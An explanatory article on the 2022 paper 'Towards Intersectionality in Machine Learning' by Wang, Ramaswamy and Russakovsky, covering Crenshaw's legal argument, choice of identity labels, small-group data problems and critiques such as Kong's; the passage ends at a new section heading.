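# Olga Russakovsky on Intersectionality in Machine Learning Fairness

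## What intersectionality means and how the 2022 study was set up

Researchers in machine learning fairness study whether predictive models work worse for some groups of people than for others, and what to do about it. For most of the field's history, they compared two groups at a time, such as men and women, or white and non-white people. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Angelina Wang, Vikram Ramaswamy and Olga Russakovsky of Princeton University ask what has to change when a study considers several identities at once, so that Black women, for example, count as a separate group. They presented the paper in Seoul in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

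Wang, the first author, was then a doctoral student working on fairness and algorithmic bias. Ramaswamy finished a Princeton doctorate in 2023 and stayed on as a lecturer. Princeton Engineering's *Diversifying AI through data collection and career development* (2024) names him as lead author of Geode, a collection of photographs of everyday objects from around the world. Russakovsky directs Princeton's Visual AI Lab and works mainly on computer vision. As a graduate student, she helped launch ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million labelled images. According to Downey's *Olga Russakovsky* (2023), ImageNet helped set off the deep learning boom. She also co-founded AI4ALL, a nonprofit that introduces students from underrepresented groups to AI.

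The paper covers three decisions that follow the choice to consider intersectionality: which identity labels to train the model on, how to handle training when each added label leaves fewer people in each group, and how to measure fairness across dozens of groups. The authors think the obvious answers all fall short: using every available label, generating artificial examples of the rare groups, and adapting two-group measures to cover more groups. In a plain-language summary with the same title as the paper, Wang (2022) wrote that the extension to intersectionality is "not as easy as simply incorporating more axes of identity", where an axis is a dimension such as race or sex.

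### Crenshaw's argument

The word "intersectionality" comes from law. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, argued that American antidiscrimination law treated race and sex separately and so missed much of what happened to Black women. Courts pictured the victim as a Black man in race cases and as a white woman in sex cases.

Her first example is *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*. General Motors hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in seniority-based layoffs during a recession. Five Black women sued. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women, all of them white, before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race case against General Motors. They answered that theirs was not purely a race claim. The court would hear a claim about race,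 about sex, or alternatively about either, "but not a combination of both".

In *Moore v Hughes Helicopter*, Moore said that the company passed over Black women for promotion. The court held that a woman who complained as a Black woman might not adequately represent white women, so Moore could not rely on statistics about women as a whole and had only the figures for Black women. Black women held between 0 and 2.2% of first-level supervisory posts in the years at issue, while white men held 70.3 to 76.8%. But the court observed that promoting two more Black women would have brought them to the expected number, and it declined to infer discrimination from so small a gap. Machine learning has the same problem whenever a subgroup, meaning the people who share a combination of identity labels, has few members in the data.

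Crenshaw expected to be accused of inconsistency, because she faults one court for treating Black women as the same as white women and another for treating them as too different. She replies with the analogy of a crossroads, where traffic comes from all four directions and an accident can involve cars from any one of them or from several. Similarly, Black women may face discrimination much as white women do, much as Black men do, or in both ways at once. Sometimes they also face discrimination specifically as Black women, which is not the sum of the other two. Because of this last possibility, she rejects the remedy of adding Black women to a framework already shaped by somebody else's experience.

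### Why separate checks fail

A fairness audit that tests for race and then for sex can go wrong in the way the *DeGraffenreid* court did. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the cleanest illustration. Take a population split evenly by race (Black or white) and by sex, with the two independent of each other, and a classifier that accepts a person if and only if that person is a Black man or a white woman. The acceptance rates are then:

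| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who reads only the margins of the table, which give acceptance rates by race alone and by sex alone, sees 50% everywhere and passes the classifier. The cells show that it accepts no Black women. The problem remains even if the auditor looks only at qualified people. If a coin flip determined who was qualified, the classifier would still accept half the qualified people of each race and each sex, but none of the qualified Black women.

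Disparities in real classifiers seldom cancel out this neatly, and a toy example cannot show how often the problem occurs. But Kearns and colleagues report similar violations after applying standard learning methods to real data. In the example, white men fare exactly as badly as Black women, which is not true of Crenshaw's cases. The example also leaves out history and power, and scholars dispute whether comparing subgroup statistics amounts to intersectionality at all.

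Checking every subgroup becomes harder as attributes are added, because each new yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of subgroups. With n binary attributes there are 2ⁿ subgroups, so two attributes make four, three make eight and ten make 1,024. Attributes with more than two values increase the number faster. In *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025), the labels for race, age and gender in a single dataset of faces combine into 126 groups. The dataset's training portion has 86,744 images, an average of about 690 per group, but the groups are not equal in size. The judge in *DeGraffenreid* had feared a similar growth in new protected classes, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

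For Kearns and colleagues, the main obstacle to checking so many subgroups is computing time. The amount of data needed to estimate all 2ⁿ averages to a given precision grows only in proportion to n, but they prove that searching the subgroups for a violation is computationally hard in the worst case, though ordinary learning methods often work in practice. Wang and colleagues point out that this approach weights the unfairness towards each group by the group's share of the population, so a small group can do badly without changing the total much. Small groups are arguably the ones that matter most in an intersectional analysis.

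Wang and colleagues surveyed the field's best-known methods. They searched nine machine learning, vision, language and fairness conferences for papers matching "fair", "fairness" or "bias" and kept those with at least 75 citations. Of the 58 papers left, 26 proposed a fairness algorithm. Sixteen of these 26 methods could handle more than a binary attribute, but only seven of the papers reported results on more than one axis of identity. Nine research teams therefore had a method that could go beyond two groups but published no test on several axes, so the single-axis habit was partly a matter of choice. Because a citation threshold favours older work, the count describes the established methods of early 2022 better than the newest ones.

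### Data and algorithms

The experiments use five prediction tasks that other researchers had built from US Census data, though no single experiment covers all five. The tasks concern income (ACSIncome), public health coverage (ACSPublicCoverage), residential mobility (ACSMobility), employment (ACSEmployment) and travel time to work (ACSTravelTime). Wang and colleagues used the 2018 records for California, which contain small groups but are still manageable to compute with. The data are tables with one row per person, and they include the detailed race labels and marital status that the study needs.

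Each task has a yes-or-no label, and the authors treat "yes" as the outcome a person would want. In the travel-time task, "yes" means a journey to work of more than 20 minutes. The authors suggest that someone might want that prediction to get a travel stipend, but admit that this example is contrived.

The baseline is a small neural network with three fully connected layers and 30 neurons in each hidden layer. It reads a person's features and demographic attributes and returns a probability that the label is "yes". Against it the authors set five fairness algorithms, which they refer to by abbreviations:

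| Algorithm | How it works |
|---|---|
| RWT | Reweights the training examples in rounds: positive examples count for less in a group the model already recognises better than average, and for more in the other groups |
| RDC | Turns "be accurate and fair" into a series of ordinary classification problems with different costs for different errors, then combines the resulting classifiers |
| LOS | Adds a penalty to the training objective that grows with the largest ratio between groups' true positive rates |
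| GRP | Mixes several logistic regression models, with probabilities chosen to make the mixture fair to overlapping groups |
| GRY | Stages a game in which a learner proposes classifiers and an auditor looks for the subgroup they treat worst; the output is the average of the learner's classifiers |

LOS, GRP and GRY were already intersectional methods, and GRY is the algorithm of Kearns and colleagues. RWT and RDC are general methods, which the authors extended by merging the axes into one, so that race and sex became a single attribute with four values, such as "Black Female". They also had to alter some of the algorithms. For example, LOS originally compared how often each group received a positive prediction, and they changed it to compare true positive rates.

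Differences in the underlying models complicate any ranking of the five methods. GRP uses logistic regression and GRY uses linear regression, while the others use the baseline's neural network where they can. When GRY beats LOS on a task, the cause may be the fairness technique or the simpler model, and the study's design cannot separate the two.

The authors ran every experiment five times and calculated 95% confidence intervals from the results. Each run used a new random seed and a new split of the data, with 49% for training, 21% for tuning and 30% for the final test.

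### The two basic measures

Most fairness measures need a cut-off, such as "accept everyone above 50%", and they can change a good deal when the cut-off moves. Wang and colleagues avoid this by working with the probabilities themselves. Write yᵢ for person i's true label (1 for yes, 0 for no) and pᵢ for the model's predicted probability of a yes. Over n people,

soft accuracy = (1/n) × Σ [ yᵢpᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)(1 − pᵢ) ]

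In words, it is the average probability that the model gave to the right answer. The fairness measure looks only at people whose true label is yes. The true positive rate of a group g, or TPR(g), is the average pᵢ among those people in g, and

max TPR difference = highest TPR(g) − lowest TPR(g), over all subgroups g

A value of zero means that the model recognises the deserving members of every subgroup equally well. The idea generalises a two-group standard known as equal opportunity. Six invented people are enough to show both calculations:

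| Person | True label | Predicted probability of yes | Probability given to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black woman | yes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Black woman | yes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Black man | yes | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| White woman | yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| White man | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| White man | no | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The last column adds up to 4.2, so soft accuracy is 4.2 ÷ 6 = 0.7. Black women have a TPR of 0.5, the average of 0.4 and 0.6. White men have a TPR of 0.9, because the man whose true label is no isn't counted. The max TPR difference is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The two groups in between don't affect it, a weakness the authors later criticise.

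When they tuned an algorithm's settings, they chose the version with the highest geometric mean of soft accuracy and (1 − max TPR difference). In the example, this is √(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.65. The rule can heavily reward closing a large gap. A network that gave everybody a probability of 0.5 would be useless as a predictor, but it would have a soft accuracy of 0.5 and no TPR gap, so it would score √(0.5 × 1), or about 0.71, which is higher than the example's score.

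### What the authors left out

Wang and colleagues study only algorithmic effects, meaning what happens to groups when a model makes predictions about them. They make no claims about the social causes of any difference they find, and they say that mathematical structure in the data does not imply a matching structure in society. Researchers on intersectionality often prefer qualitative methods because quantitative ones treat each group as uniform, and Wang and colleagues accept that quantitative work will always have this limitation.

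Their experiments were also modest in aim, meant to show that certain problems do arise with common algorithms and real data. When they had to choose a dataset, a year or a fairness measure, they took the most straightforward option in line with earlier work. One clear case is enough to show that a problem arises, but it gives little evidence of how often it arises elsewhere, such as in hospital records or another state's census returns.

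In a statement at the end of the paper, the three authors say they trained as computer scientists, have no traditional social science background, and discuss some identities of which they have no lived experience.

### Russakovsky's own statements

The 2022 paper is the main record of Russakovsky's view of intersectionality, since her talks and interviews mostly treat bias one attribute at a time. In the slides for a January 2021 talk, *Fairness in visual recognition*, she analyses gender in photographs with the caveat "gender binary here", and lists one technique's possible extension to several protected attributes as an advantage. In July 2022, a month after the FAccT conference, *Olga Russakovsky receives NSF award to address bias in computer vision* (Adarlo, 2022) reported her as saying that computer vision can suffer from racial, geographic and gender biases, with no mention of how these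 combine.

Russakovsky came closest to discussing intersectionality when she commented on a 2018 study of commercial face analysis programs. By Downey's account, the programs had error rates of 21 to 35% for darker-skinned women and under 1% for lighter-skinned men. Russakovsky said nobody has to "dig much further than that" to see the bias. The comparison is intersectional, though she did not use the word. Her examples in Schwarz (2024), *More checks make AI fairer*, each concern gender or race alone: seat belts that nobody had tested on women, and a kidney test that made treatment harder to get for African Americans.

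That interview accompanied a later paper, *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness* (2024), in which Wang, Aaron Hertzmann and Russakovsky argue against reducing fairness to one score. The paper mentions "intersectional dynamics" once, in passing, as something a separate measurement might reveal. On her home page, Russakovsky recommends Joy Buolamwini's video *AI, Ain't I a Woman*. The title echoes a speech by the Black abolitionist Sojourner Truth. Crenshaw used that speech in 1989 to ask whom feminists had in mind when they spoke of women.

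## Which identity labels to train a model on

A dataset might record the same person as Asian, as Hmong, or as a Hmong woman with a disability, and whoever trains a model on it has to decide how much of that detail to use. More detail lets the model learn patterns particular to a small group but leaves fewer examples of each pattern. Wang and colleagues discuss this trade-off in terms of heterogeneity. They call a group homogeneous if a model does best by treating all its members alike, and heterogeneous to the extent that the model would do better by distinguishing among them.

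Russakovsky and her coauthors ran two experiments on this question, and both vary the labels within race alone, which is a little odd for a paper on intersectionality. They argue that a racial label covering several ethnic groups poses much the same technical problem as one covering men and women whose sex nobody recorded, because in both cases the model gets one label for several populations. They accept that the two cases are very different socially. Neither experiment tests what happens when a developer adds, say, disability to race and sex.

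### Asian Pacific Islanders as one group, two groups or more than ten

The label "Asian Pacific Islander" dates from a late-1960s initiative to unite disparate groups, inspired by the Black civil rights movement. A 1997 federal mandate split it into "Asian" and "Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander", but the two still often appear together in data.

Wang and colleagues trained the baseline and all five fairness algorithms three times on the same people, changing only the race labels. A Hmong Californian would be labeled "Asian Pacific Islander" in the first version, "Asian" in the second and "Hmong" in the third, which had more than ten groups at that level of detail. The researchers evaluated every model the same way, by measuring the largest gap in true positive rate between those detailed groups, leaving out Black and white people.

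No single level of detail in the training labels was best throughout. On both the income and the travel-time data, some algorithms had a smaller gap when trained on a coarser set of labels, even though the test used the detailed ones. The smallest gap on the travel-time task, 0.03 ± 0.01, came from GRY trained with two groups.

The authors suggest two reasons. A model can overfit a small group, learning quirks of its few examples and doing badly on new people. Or some groups may be similar enough for a given task that pooling them provides more data. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It also reports only the gap, and a small gap does not prove that the predictor is useful.

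To keep the case study simple, the authors dropped every detailed group with fewer than 300 people, or with fewer than 30 positive or 30 negative labels. Under the study's usual split, a group of exactly 300 would supply about 147 people for training and 90 for the final test. If only 30 of the 300 had a positive label, the group's true positive rate would be based on about nine people. Overfitting is most likely in the even smaller groups that the authors dropped, so the results may understate the trouble with very detailed training labels. They also don't show how the smallest groups fare under any labelling.

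### What to do with "Other"

Any list of races leaves some people out, and surveys usually offer them a box marked "Other", but the people who choose it may mostly belong to one group. Wang and colleagues cite research on the 2000 US census which found that 97% of people who ticked "Other" for race also ticked "Hispanic" in a separate question about origin. *Nonrandom Missingness in Child Race and Ethnicity Records*, a study of child health data, reports a similar pattern in 2020, when 49.9 million Americans chose "other race", alone or in combination with another race, and 90.8% of those classified as other race were Hispanic or Latino.

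This suggests that a model should treat "Other" as a group in its own right. Wang and colleagues compared that option with two more that quantitative social scientists commonly use:

- **Separate** keeps "Other" as its own group.
- **Redistribute** gives each person in "Other" the race of their nearest neighbour, meaning the person whose recorded features are closest by straight-line distance. If a woman's record most resembles a white man's, she becomes white.
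- **Ignore** leaves the group out of training.

They judged each option by the model's AUC for people in "Other". AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. On the employment task, Separate was often the best option, as the census finding would suggest. On the income task, no option was consistently best, and Redistribute beat Separate for RWT and RDC. GRP and GRY cannot make predictions for a group missing from training, so they have no results for Ignore.

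The same fact about the same population was a reliable guide on one task but not on another. That is a fair argument for testing, although the authors left out an option they had raised, splitting "Other" into Hispanic and non-Hispanic people. Nearest-neighbour matching is also only one way to redistribute a group, and they say its results may not apply to other methods.

### The advice on labels

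Wang and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the setting to draw up candidate labels for training, then running experiments to choose among them. Their example for the first step is Crenshaw, who used race and sex because American courts were handling those categories badly. In the second step, a developer might find that a small group does better when pooled with a larger one that has similar data.

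When evaluating a model, developers should instead generally check results on the finest labels they have, and consider collecting more if an expert thinks an important group is missing, while respecting privacy. If small groups make the results noisy, developers can add error bars and also report results for the larger group. For example, a team might train on the label "Asian" and still report how the model performs for Hmong people.

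Methods that adjust a model's decisions after training are a likely exception to the warning about too many training labels. Suppose a model gives five qualified people in group A scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and five in group B scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. A shared cut-off of 0.55 accepts four people from A and two from B. Lowering B's cut-off to 0.35 accepts four from each. This method sets only one number per group, whereas the baseline network has at least 900 weights between its hidden layers. A few unusual people can distort hundreds of weights much more easily than a single cut-off. The argument is sensible, but the paper includes no experiment that tests it, and even one cut-off is unreliable if it is based on a handful of people.

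Wang and colleagues are most cautious about moving people between categories. An automatic procedure could put someone who identifies as non-binary into "male" or "female", which they call inherently harmful. Benthall and Haynes had proposed letting an algorithm discover "race-like" categories from patterns of segregation. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, replied that replacing race with such categories would be "a grave error", because it sidesteps the problem of measuring race. Wang and colleagues also favour caution, but they think recategorising may be more acceptable when experts guide it, as with "Other".

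Turcios, Smith and colleagues (2025) consider that still too permissive in *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines*. They assessed the study against five guidelines drawn from Black feminist scholarship and found it inconsistent with all five. They give it some credit for looking within the Asian Pacific Islander category, but object that nearest-neighbour reassignment compromises people's identities and merges vulnerable communities with less vulnerable ones.

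Their account makes reassignment sound like a recommendation, but Wang and colleagues tested it as one of three existing practices and then urged "extreme caution". Still, the objection exposes a weakness in the test. AUC measures how well the model ranks people in "Other", but it does not measure any harm in telling them that they belong to another race. By AUC, Redistribute was the better choice for two algorithms on the income data, so a developer who relied only on the experiment would have adopted it.

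### Later evidence for testing

A larger experiment supports the idea that training groups and evaluation groups can differ, and gives a clearer reason for it. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained 306 models on images and online comments, using four methods of reducing bias and many ways of dividing people into groups. They planted a misleading shortcut in the training data. In the chest X-ray version, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and most patients with a pacemaker had the condition while most without one did not. This pattern held for 95% of the images from one sex and 80% from the other, so a model that relies on it will do worse for one sex on new data where the pattern is absent.

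Grouping the data by the shortcut and the diagnosis worked much better than the obvious remedy of rebalancing by sex, where the gap shows up, because it let the training method give more weight to the cases that broke the pattern. Across the four datasets, grouping by the attribute where the gap appeared made overall performance worse than no intervention in 10 of 16 experiments. Averaged over two reweighting methods, accuracy for the worse-off group was 69% with that grouping, 71% with no intervention and 78% with the grouping that targeted the cause of the gap.

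Alloula and colleagues also found that splitting groups more finely made no significant difference, which seems to conflict with the overfitting explanation in the 2022 study. But most of their finer groups were random halves of existing ones, so there was nothing new to learn from them and less reason to expect harm. They also knew the cause of the bias because they had introduced it, while a developer with census data has to guess the cause.

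Testing also matters when choosing a fairness technique. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) built a toolkit that tries 12 fairness techniques, alone and in combination, on seven types of model. They used it to predict strokes within two years among 11,160 patients with an irregular heartbeat, and compared four groups defined by race and gender. Only 22.3% of the runs with a single technique reduced the gap in equalized odds, which compares both true and false positive rates, and only 27.4% reduced the gap in how often each group received a positive prediction. For combinations of techniques, both figures were 26.2%.

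The average run widened the gaps. The same techniques had narrowed them on average on synthetic data built to contain the specific bias each technique was meant to correct. Some combinations did work well on the stroke data. One cut a random forest's equalized-odds gap from 0.063 to 0.014 with little loss of accuracy. These results show that it is unsafe to assume a fairness method will help before trying it on the data in question. They do not address whether "Asian" or "Hmong" is the better training label, because Souligne and colleagues never varied how detailed the labels were.

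### Kong's three objections

All this advice assumes that dividing people into groups and comparing the results is a reasonable way to pursue intersectional fairness. At the same 2022 conference, the philosopher Youjin Kong argued in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* that it mostly isn't. Kong (2022) criticizes what had become the usual definition, that an algorithm is intersectionally fair if some statistic, such as the acceptance rate or an error rate, is roughly equal across all subgroups. The work Kong criticizes includes that of Kearns and colleagues.

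Kong first objects that this definition is about attributes, while intersectionality is about oppression. Face recognition programs do badly on Black women partly because few Black women appear in the training images. Adding the label "Black woman" does not change the causes Kong gives for that shortage: the assumptions of the people who collect images, technology companies that employ few Black women, and a labour market in which underpaid data workers risk a ban if they depart from instructions.

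The study's advice only partly addresses this. To choose labels based on knowledge of the setting, a developer must ask who faces discrimination there and how. But the advice applies only after someone has decided to build a model, and apart from the suggestion to collect more labels, it doesn't cover the rest of the process. Wang and colleagues themselves call their three considerations "necessary (albeit not sufficient!)".

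The second objection is a dilemma. If fairness requires equality among all possible subgroups, the subgroups can be divided endlessly: 30 yes-or-no attributes already produce more than a billion, many of them empty. If it requires equality only among the "relevant" subgroups, somebody has to choose them, and Kong thinks the choice will be arbitrary. Kearns and colleagues would consider only subgroups large enough for reliable statistics, but oppression is one reason some groups are so small in the data. Using only legally protected attributes would have excluded sexual orientation until recently.

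Some groups are not in the data. Kong cites Sasha Costanza-Chock, a non-binary traveller whose body sets off airport scanners whether the operator presses "male" or "female". Because the system has no non-binary category, nobody can calculate whether being non-binary is statistically relevant.

Wang and colleagues do better here because they separate the choice of training labels from the choice of groups to evaluate, which Kong treats as one decision. A developer can stop splitting the training labels when experiments show no further benefit, and that is not arbitrary in Kong's sense as long as the evaluation still covers the finer groups. But the same dilemma arises in evaluation, since "as fine as possible" has no natural stopping point other than the data, and the data may omit the people who matter most. The study's own cut-off of 300 people was a convenience in a demonstration, but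 it is a small example of what Kong describes because it removed groups from the fairness measurement for being small.

Kong's last objection is that equality of a statistic is not the same as fairness. Suppose 30 white men and three Black women apply to a philosophy graduate programme, in a field where Black women are very rare. An algorithm that admits a third of each group takes ten white men and one Black woman, reproducing the imbalance. Kong thinks fairness may require admitting two or all three of the women. More fundamentally, Kong doubts that fairness is only a matter of distributing outcomes. When a search for "black girls" returned mostly pornography, it harmed people's dignity, which acceptance rates do not measure.

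The advice on labels does not answer this objection. The Asian Pacific Islander experiment evaluates labels by the size of a gap, and a gap of zero means only that the groups are equal. The "Other" experiment evaluates them by how well the model ranks the people in that one group, which does not measure whether the resulting decisions are fair. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, propose another way to define a fair distribution, which is to ask whether a model works well enough for every group. With a minimum accuracy of 70%, a model that scores 75% for one group and 95% for another would pass. This standard does not require equality, but it would not by itself give the Black applicants in Kong's example a better chance, and it still concerns only what each group receives.

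Kong calls equalising outcomes among subgroups "a step forward" and describes it as weak fairness. Strong fairness would mean using algorithms to challenge oppression, for instance by redesigning a tool that predicts reoffending so that it supports rehabilitation. In *(Un)Fairness in AI*, a shorter version of the argument on the Blog of the APA, Kong asks how marginalised groups could become "co-producers" of such systems. Involving them is a reasonable answer to who should decide which groups are relevant, but it gives less help to a developer who has to choose between "Asian" and "Hmong" for a training run.

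### Why the axes are not interchangeable

Wang, the 2022 study's first author, returned to the problem of the endless list of identities in *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025). She argues that fairness researchers write methods for an attribute A, note that A could be "race or gender", and seldom ask whether it matters which. One well-known benchmark took stereotypes about particular groups and applied each of them to every group, producing sentences such as "Asians should not be in the STEM fields", which is nearly the opposite of the actual stereotype.

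Racism, sexism, ableism and ageism differ in ways that affect the technical work. American neighbourhoods are often segregated by race but not by gender. Disabled people may have little in common except how others treat them, so a single "disabled" label covers a very mixed group. Age changes predictably for everyone. One US employment law protects workers over 40, but a popular test of language models checks for discrimination against people over 60. The law also affects which methods a developer can use. US courts examine a government's use of race more strictly than its use of gender, so separate cut-offs by gender may be easier to defend than separate cut-offs by race.

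Wang argues that researchers must justify applying a method developed for one identity axis to another each time they do so. This doesn't mean that every axis needs its own method. A measure of pay gaps, for example, may work equally well for gender and disability.

The argument also improves on the 2022 treatment of "Other" by distinguishing why people fall outside the main categories. Multiracial people share characteristics with several racial groups, so counting them in more than one can be informative. Non-binary people are by definition outside the categories of men and women, and counting them in either could be harmful. "Some other race" was in practice largely a Hispanic category. A nearest-neighbour rule would treat all three cases alike.

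Attention to context can also shorten the list of groups. Wang, in a paper that cites Kong, writes that "only in the abstract does infinite regress become a serious problem." She gives the example of a chatbot that teaches introductory algebra. Gender, race, age and learning ability all plausibly matter, and each raises a different concern. The bot should treat boys and girls alike, for instance, but might rightly adapt word problems to a student's culture or language. Sexual orientation and marital status probably don't matter much. Combinations of attributes are worth checking when there is a specific reason to expect a problem.

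This answers the first half of Kong's dilemma well in practice but the second half less well, since somebody still has to decide what is relevant in a given context. Wang admits that expertise is not a definitive guide. The position also fits poorly with the 2022 advice from Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky to evaluate on as many groups as are known, because Wang's 2025 example is explicitly an alternative to measuring disparities across all available groups. A short list of groups is easier to interpret and act on, but it can miss a disparity nobody thought to look for.

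## What to do when a group has few examples

Some groups will be small however a developer chooses them. Machine learning researchers have long dealt with scarce data, but usually the whole label is scarce, as when a dataset has too few photographs of chairs. Wang and colleagues describe a different shortage in intersectional data. It is like having plenty of chairs but only a few wooden ones, which look different from the rest. A classifier can do well on chairs overall and still fail on the wooden ones.

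### The usual remedies

The simplest remedies are reweighting and resampling. If a dataset has 900 white men and 100 Black women, a developer can make each woman's record count nine times as much in training, or draw it nine times as often. The model still has only 100 Black women to learn from, and if one of them is unusual, her record now has nine times the influence. In some versions, the algorithm learns the weights as it trains. Wang and colleagues see a possible moral problem with this, because the model's parameters then determine whose records count for more. Their own experiments use RWT, which is based on one of the two such methods they cite.

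Other techniques generate new examples. SMOTE, a standard method for tables of data, creates an artificial record partway between two similar real ones. Wang and colleagues have no clear intuition about whether this is objectionable. Counterfactual examples, which show what someone's record would look like if they were of a different race or sex, are more contested. Critics doubt that anyone can change a person's race in the data as though it were separate from the rest of their life.

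Wang and colleagues are most troubled by artificial faces. Some researchers generate portraits to add examples of rare groups, and Wang and colleagues write that some of these images can feel "akin to the harmful performance of blackface". They do not call for a ban. Gathering more real photographs of an underrepresented group can invade people's privacy or exploit them, and artificial faces might avoid some of that harm. They also ask whether such images would be acceptable if only a model ever processed them, since the harm may come from people seeing them. They do not settle either issue.

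The second defence is weak in practice because researchers normally look at generated images to check them, and papers print samples. It also doesn't answer someone who objects to making the images, because a program decides what turning a white face into a Black one involves. But these objections have little force against using SMOTE on census records, the kind of data the study uses. The case against the usual remedies is entirely moral, and the authors ran no experiment to see how well artificial examples work.

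### The face method by Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky

Two of the study's three authors had helped develop one of the methods they question. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2020), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021, used artificial faces to break misleading correlations. If people in a set of photographs often wear hats and glasses together, a hat detector may learn to rely on glasses. To prevent this, the researchers generated pairs of faces in which both or neither wore a hat, but only one wore glasses.

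They used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which turns a list of random numbers into a realistic image. Here each list, written z, had 512 numbers. Ordinary classifiers labelled 10,000 generated faces, and from those labels the researchers found two directions in the space of lists, one towards "hat" and one towards "glasses". Simply moving along the glasses direction tends to add a hat as well, because the GAN has learned the same correlation. So they calculated the twin, z′, as

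z′ = z − 2 × [(w_g·z + b_g) / (1 − (w_g·w_t)²)] × [w_g − (w_g·w_t)w_t]

Here w_t and w_g are the hat and glasses directions, each of length one, and w_g·z + b_g is the face's glasses score. The last bracket is the glasses direction with its hat component removed, so moving along it doesn't change the hat score. The fraction sets the distance so that the glasses score changes sign, and a face that scores 3 for glasses gets a twin that scores −3.

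The researchers added 160,000 such pairs to 162,770 real photographs of celebrities, this time varying gender expression instead of glasses. For the 14 attributes whose labels did not seem to depend on gender, the gap between men and women in the rate of missed positives fell from 16.7 to 13.9 percentage points, each with a margin of error of about 5 points. Average precision, a measure of accuracy, fell from 83.9 to 83.0. The smaller gap depended on the twins. When the researchers added generated faces without them, the model was less fair than one trained on real photographs alone.

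The method was weakest where examples were scarce. For attributes that appeared overwhelmingly in one gender, it left a gap of 23.9 points, compared with 14.9 for a technique that trains a separate classifier for each group and combines them. Masculine faces with arched eyebrows made up only 2.3% of the training photographs. When the researchers constructed such faces, the ordinary classifier's eyebrow score changed by 0.41, though it should have stayed the same. The score changed by 0.094 for feminine faces without arched eyebrows, a common combination. Ramaswamy and colleagues thought that either the classifier was making mistakes on rare faces or the GAN had trouble preserving rare features. Either would be a problem for anyone trying to generate examples of a small group from a dataset that has few of them.

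The paper mentions race as a source of bias, but its experiments changed only gender expression, age and glasses, including one that varied age and gender together. The authors explained that they used glasses in the illustrations because altering more sensitive traits could perpetuate harmful stereotypes. They raised this concern before the 2022 study, and the comparison with blackface applies most directly to changing race, which they never tested.

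### Learning about Black women from Black men and white women

Wang and colleagues propose using real data from related groups. A model might learn something about Black women from data on Black men, who share their race, and white women, who share their sex. Whether this works depends on predictivity, the paper's term for how a group's features relate to its labels, apart from the base rate (the share of the group whose true label is yes). If owning a car goes with long commutes among Black women but short ones among white men, the two groups differ in predictivity. If car ownership relates to commute length in the same way for both groups but fewer Black women have long commutes, only the base rates differ, and a separate cut-off for each group can correct for that.

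Their first experiment asks whether it matters whose data the model learns from. They trained the baseline network on one group at a time, with the same number of people each time, and always tested it on Black women, the smallest of the four groups. The scores are AUCs, which ignore base rates, with 95% margins:

| Task | Trained on Black women | Trained on white women | Trained on Black men | Trained on white men |
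|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 ± 2 | 77 ± 2 | 75 ± 1 | 76 ± 1 |
| Public coverage | 74 ± 1 | 71 ± 1 | 73 ± 2 | 72 ± 2 |
| Travel time | 67 ± 2 | 63 ± 2 | 64 ± 2 | 59 ± 1 |

(The paper's text once lists the residential mobility task in place of public coverage, but its table and its discussion of the results use public coverage.)

For the income task, data from any group worked about equally well. For the other two tasks, the model did best when trained on data from Black women, and the authors conclude that having too few Black women in the training data could cause harm.

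The evidence for this conclusion is stronger on travel time than on public coverage. The margin on a difference between two scores is roughly the square root of the sum of their squared margins. On public coverage, Black women's own data beat white women's by 3 ± 1.4 points, which is a clear difference, but the leads over white men's data (2 ± 2.2) and Black men's (1 ± 2.2) could be chance. On travel time, the leads are 4 ± 2.8 over white women's data, 3 ± 2.8 over Black men's and 8 ± 2.2 over white men's. All three exceed their margins, though the lead over Black men's data only just does. These calculations assume the runs are independent and use rounded figures.

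The second experiment covers only the two tasks where a difference appeared. The authors looked for the mix of white women and Black men that gave the best AUC for Black women on a validation set. They then replaced part of that mix with Black women, keeping the total constant. If the AUC rises, Black women's records contain something that the related groups' records lack. The authors call this an intersectional predictivity difference.

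On public coverage, including Black women hardly raised the score, so learning from related groups largely worked. On travel time, the model appeared to miss something when it learned only from those groups. But the two confidence intervals overlapped except at the largest number of Black women, where including them gave a slightly higher score. Wang and colleagues call these results "somewhat noisy" and say only that there may be an extra effect.

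The success on public coverage is also less impressive than it sounds, because Black men's data alone had already come within a point of Black women's own, leaving borrowing very little to make up. Borrowing seemed to fall short on travel time, where the shortfall was larger. The paper offers a test to run before borrowing, and recommends that algorithms use the links between groups instead of treating "Black Female" as an unrelated category. It does not offer a working method, because choosing the best mix required Black women's records, and a developer who has few such records for training will usually have few for validation too.

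The authors say the missing points in the travel-time result do not measure the discrimination Crenshaw described, which Black women face specifically as Black women. A model might borrow successfully even if nobody can understand gender in society apart from race. They add that relying too much on borrowing could defeat the purpose of intersectionality, and that groups with a shared label may not share patterns. Gay men and gay women, for example, may differ in predictivity.

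### The review by Ovalle and colleagues

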